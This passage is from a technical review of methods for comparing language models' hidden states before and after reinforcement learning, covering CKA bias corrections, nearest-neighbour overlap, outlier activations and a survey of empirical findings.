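Giving both checkpoints the same text keeps the rows matched, but it leaves out an important effect of RL, the change in what the model writes. Suppose RL has trained a model to check its work. Many of the tokens it writes while solving a problem then belong to checks. News articles contain hardly any such passages, so a high similarity score on them is weak evidence about the model's hidden states while it is checking.

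Reasoning traces are closer to what the model does in use, but it matters which checkpoint wrote them. Traces from the starting checkpoint contain few of the behaviors that RL added. Using the RL checkpoint's traces includes those behaviors, but makes the starting checkpoint process text it would rarely have produced. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a distillation study, used 200 texts of up to 512 tokens from the same pool as the answers that models wrote during training. Scoring each checkpoint's traces separately would show how much the choice matters for a given pair of checkpoints.

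The choice of text also affects the score because an index can only measure features that vary across the inputs. In the previous section's invented example, two checkpoints shared a topic feature with a variance of 100, and RL had replaced a small feature (variance 5) with an unrelated one. Linear CKA was 0.9975 on text about many topics. If all the text is about one topic, the topic feature is constant and centring removes it. Only the two small features remain, so linear CKA approaches 0 as the number of inputs grows.

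For the same reason, pooling different kinds of text can raise the score. If half the rows come from web pages and half from mathematics problems, the difference between the two may well be the direction of greatest variance in both matrices, and a change within the mathematics problems will barely affect the score. It's safer to calculate a separate score for each kind of text. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) does this for small models trained on artificial grammars, calculating CKA separately for sequences from the full grammar and from one part of it.

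*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025), the largest study of how scores vary across datasets, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Pairs with a very high or very low average CKA scored about the same on every dataset, while pairs in the middle of the range varied most. This is partly arithmetic, since a pair can't average close to 1 unless nearly all its scores are close to 1. A checkpoint and the model trained from it with RL will often average close to 1, so stable scores across several datasets add less evidence than they seem to.

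Still, a similarity index can sometimes detect a difference in behaviour using text that doesn't bring it out. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model. The copies were about equally accurate on the task they had trained on, but some failed badly on a harder test where counting shared words gives the wrong answer. CKA on the ordinary task data separated these copies from the others in the later layers, although that data wasn't designed to expose the failure.

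### From tokens to rows

A prompt of 50 tokens gives 50 hidden states per layer. A researcher can keep them all as separate rows, as Chan and colleagues do, or average them into one row, as *PRISM* does for each of its 200 prompts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of 14 language models on reasoning problems, uses only the hidden state of the last input token.

An invented case shows how much this can matter. Every prompt has 50 tokens. Each hidden state contains a topic feature that is constant within a prompt and has a variance of 100 across prompts. RL adds a new feature at the last token only, with a value of +10 for half the prompts and −10 for the other half, regardless of topic. In a variant, RL instead adds +10 at the last token of every prompt.

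| What one row is | Linear CKA, new feature is +10 or −10 | Linear CKA, new feature is always +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.707 | 1 |
| Each token | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Mean over the prompt | 0.9999999 | 1 |

Averaging over tokens divides the new feature by 50 and its variance by 2,500. CKA then squares the variance, so the change has almost no effect on the score. With one row per token, the feature keeps its full size but appears in only one row out of 50, which reduces its variance from 100 to 2. The last-token matrix has the full variance of 100.

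Part of this ranking reverses when every prompt receives the same addition. Centring then removes the addition from the last-token matrix and from the averages. It remains only in the token-level matrix, as a difference between last tokens and other tokens.

Averaging representations over a prompt's tokens cancels detail specific to individual words and leaves what is common to the whole prompt. This makes it useful for studying how a model organizes topics or tasks, but poor for detecting changes at the few tokens where a model starts to backtrack or call a tool.

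### Too few inputs

Ordinary CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs relative to dimensions. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is an input's inner product with itself, which is always positive. The off-diagonal entries are small by comparison, because two unrelated inputs are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. The diagonal entries therefore dominate both Gram matrices, and the cosine between the matrices is high whatever the models represent.

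Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for two unrelated random matrices. When both have N rows and P columns, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

The formula assumes that all dimensions have the same variance, which is far from true of hidden states. For uneven variances, the same calculation replaces P with the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, define it as

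$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The table gives the chance level for a model with 1,536 dimensions if all are equally strong, and if the participation ratio is only 50.

| Inputs | 1,536 equally strong dimensions | Participation ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
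| 20,000 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the bias persists even when two representations share a genuine signal. If both checkpoints have the same participation ratio γ, the bias multiplies the score's distance from 1 by roughly N/(N + γ), where N is the number of inputs. With 200 inputs and a participation ratio of 200, a true CKA of 0.90 is measured as about 0.95, so half of the change is lost.

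Debiased CKA removes the diagonal. It starts from the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ, sets every diagonal entry to zero, and centres what is left with slightly different divisors from the usual ones. For i ≠ j,

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{N-2}\sum_{l}K_{il}-\frac{1}{N-2}\sum_{k}K_{kj}+\frac{1}{(N-1)(N-2)}\sum_{k,l}K_{kl}$$

and the diagonal of K̃ stays at zero. The same steps turn L into L̃, and the score is again a cosine:

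$$\text{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

Debiased CKA can be negative, and for unrelated matrices it falls on either side of zero. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with others with 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They also compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. They then shuffled the pictures in the brain data so that the rows no longer matched. This lowered ordinary CKA only slightly, but debiased CKA dropped to zero.

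Some bias survives, because the correction makes the numerator unbiased but not the ratio as a whole. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and none of the squared Procrustes distance either. They therefore study a relative of CKA without the division. Centered kernel distance (CKD) is based on the average squared difference between the two models' centred inner products, k̄ and h̄, over pairs of inputs u and u′:

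$$\text{CKD}^2=\mathbb{E}_{u,u'}\big[(\bar k(u,u')-\bar h(u,u'))^2\big]$$

This quantity does have an unbiased estimator, and Xiong and colleagues bound its error. For M inputs, and N_X and N_Y units sampled from the two networks,

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\widehat{\text{CKD}}{}^2\big)<C\,\big(\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\big),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}$$

The rate doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are, so varied text doesn't by itself require vastly more samples. The bound is also tighter when the two networks are more alike, which should help when comparing a model before and after RL.

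It is hard to apply there for two reasons. It assumes that the units are random samples drawn independently from each network, as with electrodes in a brain, but two checkpoints share one set of dimensions and a researcher can read them all. The constant C also grows with at least the fourth power of the activations, and some activations in language models are enormous. Without the division, CKD also depends on the size of the hidden states, so one can't easily compare layer 5 with layer 30.

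Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. Gröger and colleagues show that with k neighbours and N inputs, the plain share of common neighbours between unrelated models averages k/(N − 1), which is 5% for 10 neighbours among 200 inputs and 0.1% among 10,000. Adding inputs also makes the index test finer distinctions, because the ten nearest of 10,000 inputs are much closer than the ten nearest of 200, so the overlap tends to fall. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) find that the overlap stays nearly stable in several comparisons of vision and language models if k grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

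### Error bars and baselines

Many studies report a bootstrap interval. A bootstrap draws new samples from the inputs already collected, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score for each sample. The spread of these scores indicates how much the score depends on which inputs were in the set. *Convergence Without Understanding*, for example, gives 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples.

A bootstrap interval doesn't reveal bias, because every resample has the same shortage of inputs. Two unrelated random matrices with 200 rows and 1,536 columns would produce a narrow interval at or above 0.88, even though the correct score is zero. Resampling also increases the bias, because repeated inputs put large matching entries off the diagonal of both Gram matrices, and even the debiased formula doesn't remove them.

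Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so 200 texts of 512 tokens provide fewer than 100,000 independent inputs, and a bootstrap should resample whole texts. Xiong and colleagues warn that the bootstrap becomes unreliable when CKD is at or near zero, as it would be for two almost identical checkpoints. In that case, they suggest a permutation test or a different kind of resampling.

Canonical correlations are biased upward because CCA finds the combinations of directions that correlate best in the sample. With 64 directions from each of two unrelated models and 200 inputs, the expected average squared correlation is 64/199, or 0.32, and random-matrix theory gives a highest correlation of about 0.93 before squaring. In real language models, *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found first canonical correlations of 0.667 and 0.817 in two settings, even with equally many random coordinates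 in place of those associated with a behaviour. The mean correlations were much lower, at 0.222 and 0.233.

The remedy is to find the directions on one set of texts and measure the correlations on another, as Gorbett and Jana do. Directions that fit only noise in the first set will then correlate weakly in the second.

A shuffled baseline works for any index. The researcher permutes the rows of one matrix, so that each input is paired with a random other one, and recalculates the score many times. Gröger and colleagues take a high quantile τ of the resulting scores as the new zero and rescale:

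$$s_{\text{calibrated}}=\frac{\max(s-\tau,\,0)}{1-\tau}$$

Rescaling against the baseline τ lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.75 if τ is 0.80, but leaves it at about 0.95 if τ is 0.05. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses random subspaces instead of shuffled rows, and gets a CKA baseline of about 0.2 or less. Such baselines test whether two models are related at all, which is already known for a checkpoint and a model trained from it. They set the bottom of the scale, but don't show how far a score must fall below 1 to indicate a meaningful change.

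The choice of layers also affects the baseline. Studies of unrelated models often search all pairs of layers and report the highest score, which rises by chance as the number of pairs grows. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the search on shuffled data, and find that the apparent rise of CKA with model size largely disappears. Shi and colleagues dispute this conclusion. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85, which they attribute to the chance level of the maximum growing with a model's effective dimension. When the layers were fixed, the trend in language models kept its sign after correction. RL comparisons can avoid the problem by comparing each layer only with the same layer in the other checkpoint.

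### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In many language models, a few extremely large activation values can determine the score. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes outlier dimensions, which take extreme values for most inputs, from massive activations, which occur only at particular tokens. Massive activations occur mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), they are always in the same few dimensions, appear in the early layers, last through the middle ones and fade near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) find in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations make the hidden states at those tokens nearly constant, so the activations work almost like fixed parameters of the model.

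In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single principal direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. If that direction holds 97% of the variance, and RL leaves it unchanged but replaces everything else with unrelated content, linear CKA will still be at least 0.97²/(0.97² + 0.03²), or 0.999. At 99.9%, SVCCA with the usual 99% threshold would keep only that direction. Neither debiasing nor shuffling exposes the problem, because the same tokens have massive activations in both checkpoints.

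Yang and colleagues measured how unusually large dimensions affect CKA in language models. They compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B, which score 24.5% and 82.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. CKA between the two models' middle layers reached 0.99 and averaged 0.98 across the whole middle block, with little difference between layers at matching depths and layers far apart. In all five models they examined, the largest dimension was 32 to 83 times the size of the median one. After they removed the largest 1% of dimensions from each model, the best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth, although the last layers matched at only 0.38.

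One of their pairs is JustRL-1.5B and the checkpoint its RL training started from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Matching layers in the two models have a CKA of 0.983. The models share 93% of their largest dimensions, so some of the similarity may come from those dimensions. But layers also matched clearly better at the same depth than at different depths. Massive activations that persist from layer to layer wouldn't produce that pattern alone, so the score probably reflects some finer similarity as well.

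Some measurements find weaker dominance. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension holds about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five together hold about 19%, ranging from 4% to 31% across models. A principal direction can combine several dimensions, which may explain part of the gap. The result also depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model.

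Excluding the first token can make almost as much difference. Delisle and Tan found that this reduced the leading direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remained 99.7%. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) finds massive activations in Gemma-2 models only when the input includes the special token that marks the beginning of a text.

Averaging over a prompt doesn't remove the first token's influence. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged over all tokens and got a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for any two words, even random ones, until it left out the first position. Centring would remove the first token's contribution if it were the same in every row, but it varies with prompt length. A value of 8,000 at the first token adds 160 to the mean of a 50-token prompt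 and 80 to that of a 100-token prompt. The averages may then differ mainly by prompt length, which is identical for both checkpoints.

Researchers have several ways to stop a few extreme dimensions or tokens from dominating the score. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five highest-variance dimensions from both matrices before calculating CKA. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) recommends standardising the dimensions, after finding that one to five of them drove most of the variation in similarity scores. Researchers can also use the hidden states after normalisation, which gives the token vectors similar lengths. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) notes that activations taken before normalisation depend heavily on outliers and on the scale of the residual stream.

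None of these corrections is neutral, because the outliers are useful to the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* traces outlier dimensions in the last layer to a heuristic of predicting frequent words. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model to match a larger one's hidden states, leaving the massive dimensions out of the target lowered the small model's final MATH-500 score from 11.3% to 5.6%. A change in those dimensions could therefore matter, and a similarity score computed without them would miss it. It is better to report the score both with and without them.

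### What a report needs to state

A reader can interpret a similarity score only if the report gives:

- the text, and which model wrote any reasoning traces in it
- what one row stands for, and whether the first token and special tokens are included
- where in each layer the hidden states come from, and which layers are compared
- the number of separate texts, rows and dimensions
- the exact formula, including any debiasing, the cut-off for SVCCA or the value of k, and whether the correlations come from held-out text
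- the score after shuffling, and what the error bars resample
- the score with and without the largest dimensions

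## How similar reinforcement-trained models are to their starting points

Linear CKA between a language model's representations before and after RL is usually close to 1. Measures of finer detail, such as whether hidden states keep the same nearest neighbours, fall further, and how far depends on the RL run and the input text.

Chan and colleagues sort the measures into three levels, in a framework called hierarchical representation similarity analysis (HRSA). The representation level concerns the axes of the hidden-state space, so its measures, dimension-wise correlation and the fitted Procrustes rotation, must change when the whole space rotates. The geometry level concerns how inputs lie relative to one another, so its measures must stay the same under rotation but change under stretching. Linear CKA measures the overall arrangement, and k-NN overlap measures the local one. The function-level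 test is whether a linear classifier fitted to one model's hidden states still works on the other's. Training can disturb one level and leave another intact, so a high score at one level doesn't guarantee a high score at another.

### Linear CKA before and after RL

The most precise figures come from Runwal and colleagues, who took three 8-billion-parameter models through mid-training and then RL. Granite-3.3 and LLaMA-3.1 are ordinary transformers. Nemotron-H has only four attention layers and relies mostly on Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text. For each checkpoint, they used 200 Wikipedia passages, 200 web pages and 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

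RL barely changed the models' hidden states, as measured by linear CKA. For each combination of the three models and three kinds of text, the lowest score at any layer was between 0.9993 and 0.9999. Mid-training changed the hidden states far more. The table lists each checkpoint's lowest CKA score on GSM8K and its pass rate on 200 MATH-500 problems.

| Model | CKA, base vs mid-trained | CKA, mid-trained vs RL | Pass rate, base | Pass rate, mid-trained | Pass rate, RL |
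|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | about 0.63 | 0.9997 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 0.78 | 0.9996 | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | about 0.41 | 0.9993 | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

The effect of mid-training varied with the model and the text. Granite's CKA score was lowest at its final layer, where it was about 0.89 on Wikipedia and web pages but 0.63 on GSM8K (a caption in the paper gives 0.55). Nemotron-H's score was lowest at layer 48 and rose to about 0.75 at the final layer. LLaMA changed most on web pages, with a score of about 0.71 at layer 29. In all three models, the scores between base and RL checkpoints followed almost the same curve as those between base and mid-trained checkpoints, so nearly all the change measured by CKA happened before RL began.

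The size of a change in CKA doesn't predict how much accuracy improves. Mid-training altered Nemotron-H's hidden states more than those of the other two models, yet its pass rate fell by 5 points. RL then raised the pass rate by 21 points but barely changed CKA.

Some of RL's gains in the table may come from finishing answers within the 7,680-token limit rather than from solving harder problems. Runwal and colleagues note that mid-trained models sometimes repeat themselves without stopping, which their RL stage penalised. In a separate evaluation with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, RL raised LLaMA's MATH-500 score only from about 74% to between 77% and 79%. But RL made a larger difference on other tests. It raised Granite's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 29.1% to as much as 52.9%.

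The reported minimum CKA scores may be slightly too high because Runwal and colleagues calculated them on random subsets of only 100 passages. By the approximation in the previous section, a measured 0.9993 corresponds to a true score of about 0.9990 if the hidden states have 50 effective dimensions, or about 0.97 in the extreme case of 4,000 equally strong dimensions. The formula in the paper also omits the centring step. If the code omits it too, any large component common to all passages would push the scores towards 1. The low scores for mid-training show that the method can detect a change, although mid-training may have altered the common component itself.

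The choice of text and rows is a more serious limitation. The GSM8K inputs contain only questions, without the long reasoning that RL trains the models to produce. Averaging over each passage also dilutes any change that affects only a few tokens. So the scores are good evidence that RL preserved the broad arrangement of passages and questions, but weak evidence about hidden states in the middle of a solution.

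Other RL runs may lower CKA more. Yang and colleagues' score of 0.983 for JustRL-1.5B is about 24 times as far from 1 as the lowest score in Runwal and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different models, RL recipes and texts, so it isn't clear which of these accounts for the gap.

Chan and colleagues used long reasoning traces, with one row per token in the activation matrices. Linear CKA remained high for RLVR and dropped for distillation, but they show these results only as heatmaps. They describe RLVR as close to an isometry, a transformation that preserves all distances. High CKA can't establish that, because directions with little variance barely affect CKA, and their own neighbour measurements suggest that RLVR is not close to an isometry.

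None of the five studies in this section reports SVCCA or PWCCA. SVCCA would be a useful check on the CKA results, because it is more sensitive to changes in weak features.

### Nearest neighbours

For their main comparison, Chan and colleagues averaged k-NN overlap across layers for the distillation pair and the RLVR pair described in the first section. The RLVR run was unusually long.

| Training | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
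|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| Prolonged RLVR | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |

These are Jaccard scores, so 0.484 means that about 65% of each token's ten nearest neighbours were the same before and after RLVR, compared with about 13% for distillation. RLVR preserved far more of the local arrangement, but about a third of the neighbours still changed.

Chan and colleagues suggest that RLVR groups related reasoning steps together without altering the overall geometry of the hidden states. But small, meaningless changes to the hidden states could also lower the overlap score. A long reasoning trace contains many tokens with very similar hidden states, such as the same symbol in successive lines of algebra, so small changes could easily reorder a token's nearest neighbours. The higher overlap at k = 50 fits this explanation, because a token that drops out of the nearest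 five may still be among the nearest 50. Adding a little random noise to the starting checkpoint's hidden states would show how much overlap small changes remove.

The text used for the comparison also limits the result. A third model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the reasoning traces, so neither checkpoint was processing text it had generated. The main analysis used the hardest set, which started with 57 competition problems. Another model judged the answers, and only the 32 traces with correct answers were kept, which is a small number of independent texts.

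Chan and colleagues also call the local changes irreversible. They used contrastive learning to turn each model into an embedding model, which represents a whole text as one vector so that a search system can compare texts. Contrastive learning pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. After both models in the RLVR pair received the same training, their axes aligned more closely and their CKA rose, but their k-NN overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.484 to 0.474.

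A neighbour overlap of 0.474 isn't enough to show that the changes RL made are permanent. Contrastive learning rearranges neighbours, so it could remove old differences and introduce new ones. Two contrastive runs from the same checkpoint, with different random seeds, might also share only half of their neighbours. Without that baseline, the overlap is hard to interpret.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL and SFT using better-matched models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on new tasks with each method and selected an RL model and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task. They then measured how similar each was to the starting checkpoint on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training. CKNNA, which combines CKA with shared neighbours, was 0.94 for the RL model and 0.56 for the SFT model.

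The two runs started from the same checkpoint and reached similar accuracy, so a difference in how much each model learned probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.94 and 0.56. RL also had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. But the paper covers models trained on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and doesn't specify which task these scores come from. It also omits the layer, the number of paragraphs and the value of k, which all affect CKNNA. The gap is large enough to be informative, but neither score can be compared with scores from other papers.

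### Whether the axes stay in place

Chan and colleagues calculated the inverse row entropy of the Procrustes rotation for eight pairs of models to find out whether features stayed on the same axes, which CKA and k-NN overlap can't show. A score of 1 means no dimensions mixed. PPO, DAPO and PSR in the table are other RL algorithms.

| Starting checkpoint | Trained checkpoint | Training | Reasoning traces | MMLU-Pro |
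|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 0.108 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Prolonged GRPO | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | DAPO | 0.437 | 0.971 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | zero_ppo_think_Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 0.634 | 0.992 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Polaris-7B-Preview | DAPO | 0.658 | 0.962 |
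| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-PSR | PSR | 0.812 | 0.984 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo | GRPO | 0.948 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen-2.5-0.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo | GRPO | 0.992 | 0.998 |

The rotation after prolonged RLVR has a score of 0.161, close to distillation's 0.108 and far from the 0.948 and 0.992 of the two short SimpleRL-Zoo runs. This contradicts Chan and colleagues' description of the rotation as nearly a permutation (a reordering of the axes). Their description does fit the same pair after contrastive training, when its score was 0.863.

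In a random rotation of 1,536 dimensions, the average row entropy is about 0.73 below its maximum of log 1,536, or 7.34, so the inverse row entropy is 0.73/7.34, or about 0.10. Distillation scores almost exactly the same as a random rotation, and prolonged RLVR scores only a little higher. In terms of entropy, the fitted rotation spreads each dimension over the equivalent of about 470 dimensions after prolonged RLVR and 700 after distillation, but only about 1.5 after the SimpleRL-Zoo run on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

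Poorly aligned weak directions may exaggerate the change in the fitted rotation. Dimension-wise correlation avoids that problem. Its heatmaps show substantially higher correlations for RLVR than for distillation, although prolonged RLVR departs from the starting axes more clearly than the other RL runs do. Prolonged RLVR therefore probably moved the axes, but less than the score of 0.161 suggests.

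Chan and colleagues conclude that the axes drift only under prolonged training. But on reasoning traces, the seven RLVR pairs range from 0.161 to 0.992, with no obvious gap between prolonged and ordinary runs. Polaris-4B, for example, scores only 0.437. The runs also differ in model size, algorithm, training data and starting checkpoint, so the table can't isolate the effect of training length. On MMLU-Pro, all the RLVR pairs except the prolonged one score above 0.96, so comparisons that use only ordinary exam questions would miss most of the variation between RL runs.

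Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, use two other measures that depend on the original axes or the amount of variance. The first is the mean principal angle. They find the k strongest directions in each checkpoint's hidden-state space and measure the angles between the two sets. The second, spectrum drift, compares how far the hidden states spread along those directions. With V for a matrix of the k strongest directions and σ for singular values,

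$$\text{MPA}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\sigma_i\big(V_XV_Y^{\top}\big),\qquad \text{drift}=\frac{\lVert\sigma(X)-\sigma(Y)\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma(X)\rVert_2}$$

Both measures were consistently small for RL and much larger for SFT, although the paper shows the values only in graphs. A small angle is evidence that RL didn't rotate the strongest directions, and CKA can't provide that evidence.

However, neither measure shows whether the same inputs stay in corresponding positions. Randomly shuffling the rows of Y would give every input another input's hidden state but leave V and σ unchanged. Both measures would then show no change, while CKA and k-NN overlap would fall sharply. The measures describe the space that the hidden states occupy, so they need to be used with an index that takes individual inputs into account.

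*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares activations directly. It mainly tests whether a probe that detects harmful requests still works after distillation or instruction tuning, but a preliminary run also included SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints, trained by RL directly from base models with about 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt's vector was the average of the activations at its last eight tokens.

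| | SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with the base model's activations | 0.9998 or higher | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| Change in the direction from safe to unsafe prompts | cosine of at least 0.999, or under 3° | 30.5° to 35.1° |

The relative distance between the base model's and the RL checkpoint's activations was only 0.6% to 1.8%. Raw cosines depend heavily on a few very large dimensions, as Tsatsos notes, so a value near 1 could hide changes in the smaller ones. The nearly unchanged safety direction makes a large change in that feature unlikely. The distilled models' angles come from the main experiment. The preliminary run's records are less complete and don't identify which of three RL checkpoints for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it used.

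Tsatsos dropped the SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints from the main study because they had barely changed from their starting models, and testing whether a probe survives change requires a model that has changed. Tsatsos cautions that these checkpoints are not evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The same limitation applies to much of this research, including the two highest Procrustes scores in Chan and colleagues' table, which also came from the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe.

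### Whether old readouts still work

Chan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise the topic of news articles from the starting checkpoint's hidden states, then applied it unchanged to the trained checkpoint. The classifier transferred better after RLVR than after SFT. The AUC of Tsatsos's probe for harmful requests changed by at most 0.002 on the SimpleRL-Zoo checkpoints. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one.

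The two tests suggest that researchers can keep using a probe trained before RL. But news topic is a broad feature of the text, and RLVR on mathematics is unlikely to change how a model represents it. The harmfulness probe is more relevant to safety, but it was tested on checkpoints that had barely changed. Both results provide little evidence about probes for something that RL directly trains, such as whether the model is about to check its work.

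Chan and colleagues tested whether reasoning models make better embedding models, and their results also bear on how much RLVR changes a model. They trained embedding models from each reasoning model and its base model, using the same recipe and about 1.6 million examples. In four RLVR pairs, the two models' scores on a broad multilingual benchmark differed by at most 0.19 points. Qwen3-0.6B, which they classify as an SFT model, scored 12 points lower than its base model.

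That contrast relies on one SFT pair and one benchmark. On a code benchmark, the same SFT pair differed by 0.99 points and the RLVR pairs by up to 0.67. On a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, the SFT pair differed by 0.65 points and the RLVR pairs by up to 0.45. Further training can also compensate for differences between starting checkpoints. Equal scores afterwards show that RLVR didn't damage what the embedding models needed, but they don't show how much the hidden states had changed before contrastive training.

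### Why RL might change so little

One explanation is that RL is on-policy, so the model learns from its own latest answers. Ordinary SFT may train the model on answers very unlike anything it would write.

Shenfeld and colleagues express the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that p is the model's distribution over answers to a question and S is the set of correct answers. Many distributions q contain only correct answers. The one closest to p is p itself with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up:

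$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(S)}\ \text{ for } y\in S,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p)=-\log p(S)$$

If the model is right a quarter of the time, this distribution diverges from the original by log 4, or about 1.4, regardless of answer length. SFT on one fixed answer can require a much larger change. If the answer has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the divergence is −1,000 × log 0.9, or about 105.

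Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. The proof assumes that the set of possible models has a particular geometric shape, which is generally not true of neural networks. They present the theorem as an explanation for why RL tends to stay close to the starting model, and they also tested this tendency.

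RL differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own answers and also learns from wrong answers by making them less likely. To separate these two effects, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO has both features, while a second version of RL learned only from the model's correct answers. SimPO uses wrong answers but takes all its examples from other sources, and SFT has neither feature. The two methods that used the model's own answers reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL divergence and less forgetting. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

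These results explain why the outputs stay close to the original model's, but they don't directly explain the hidden states, because the paper reports no similarity scores for the four methods. Its experiments on a small image classifier suggest that changes in outputs and hidden states are not closely linked. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the distance between old and new activations accounted for only 52–55%. Models trained by different methods could have had similar changes in their activations but different amounts of forgetting.

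A second explanation is that RL barely changes the weights. Runwal and colleagues divided the size of the weight change in each training stage by the size of the original weights. For Granite, this ratio was 0.175 for mid-training and 0.0003 for RL, almost 600 times smaller. For Nemotron-H, the figures were 0.112 and 0.0003. If the weights hardly change, the hidden states are likely to stay similar too, though a small change in a sensitive direction can still have a large effect.

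Much of that difference follows from the training settings. Runwal and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for 25,000 steps of mid-training and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for 1,000 steps of RL. They used the AdamW optimiser, which usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. Over all the steps, allowing for the decline in the learning rate, a weight could therefore move by at most about 0.7 in mid-training and 0.00025 in RL. Because these limits are so different, the comparison can't show that small changes are intrinsic to RL.

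Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL and SFT at more closely matched learning rates, from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL and from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, and still found much higher similarity after RL. A low learning rate therefore probably isn't the whole explanation.

In Runwal and colleagues' experiments, the gains from RL depended much more on the starting checkpoint than on how far the weights moved. When they applied RL to Granite's base model without mid-training, the relative weight change was about the same as with mid-training, at 0.0004, but scores on the AIME mathematics competition stayed near zero.

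Several researchers describe RL's weight changes as sparse as well as small. In Granite, about 96% of the weights changed by less than 1% during RL, compared with 9% during mid-training. Runwal and colleagues call this a targeted refinement. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their own runs to rounding. They had stored the weights in bfloat16, a number format that can represent changes only in steps of roughly 0.4–0.8% of a weight's size, so smaller updates were lost. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

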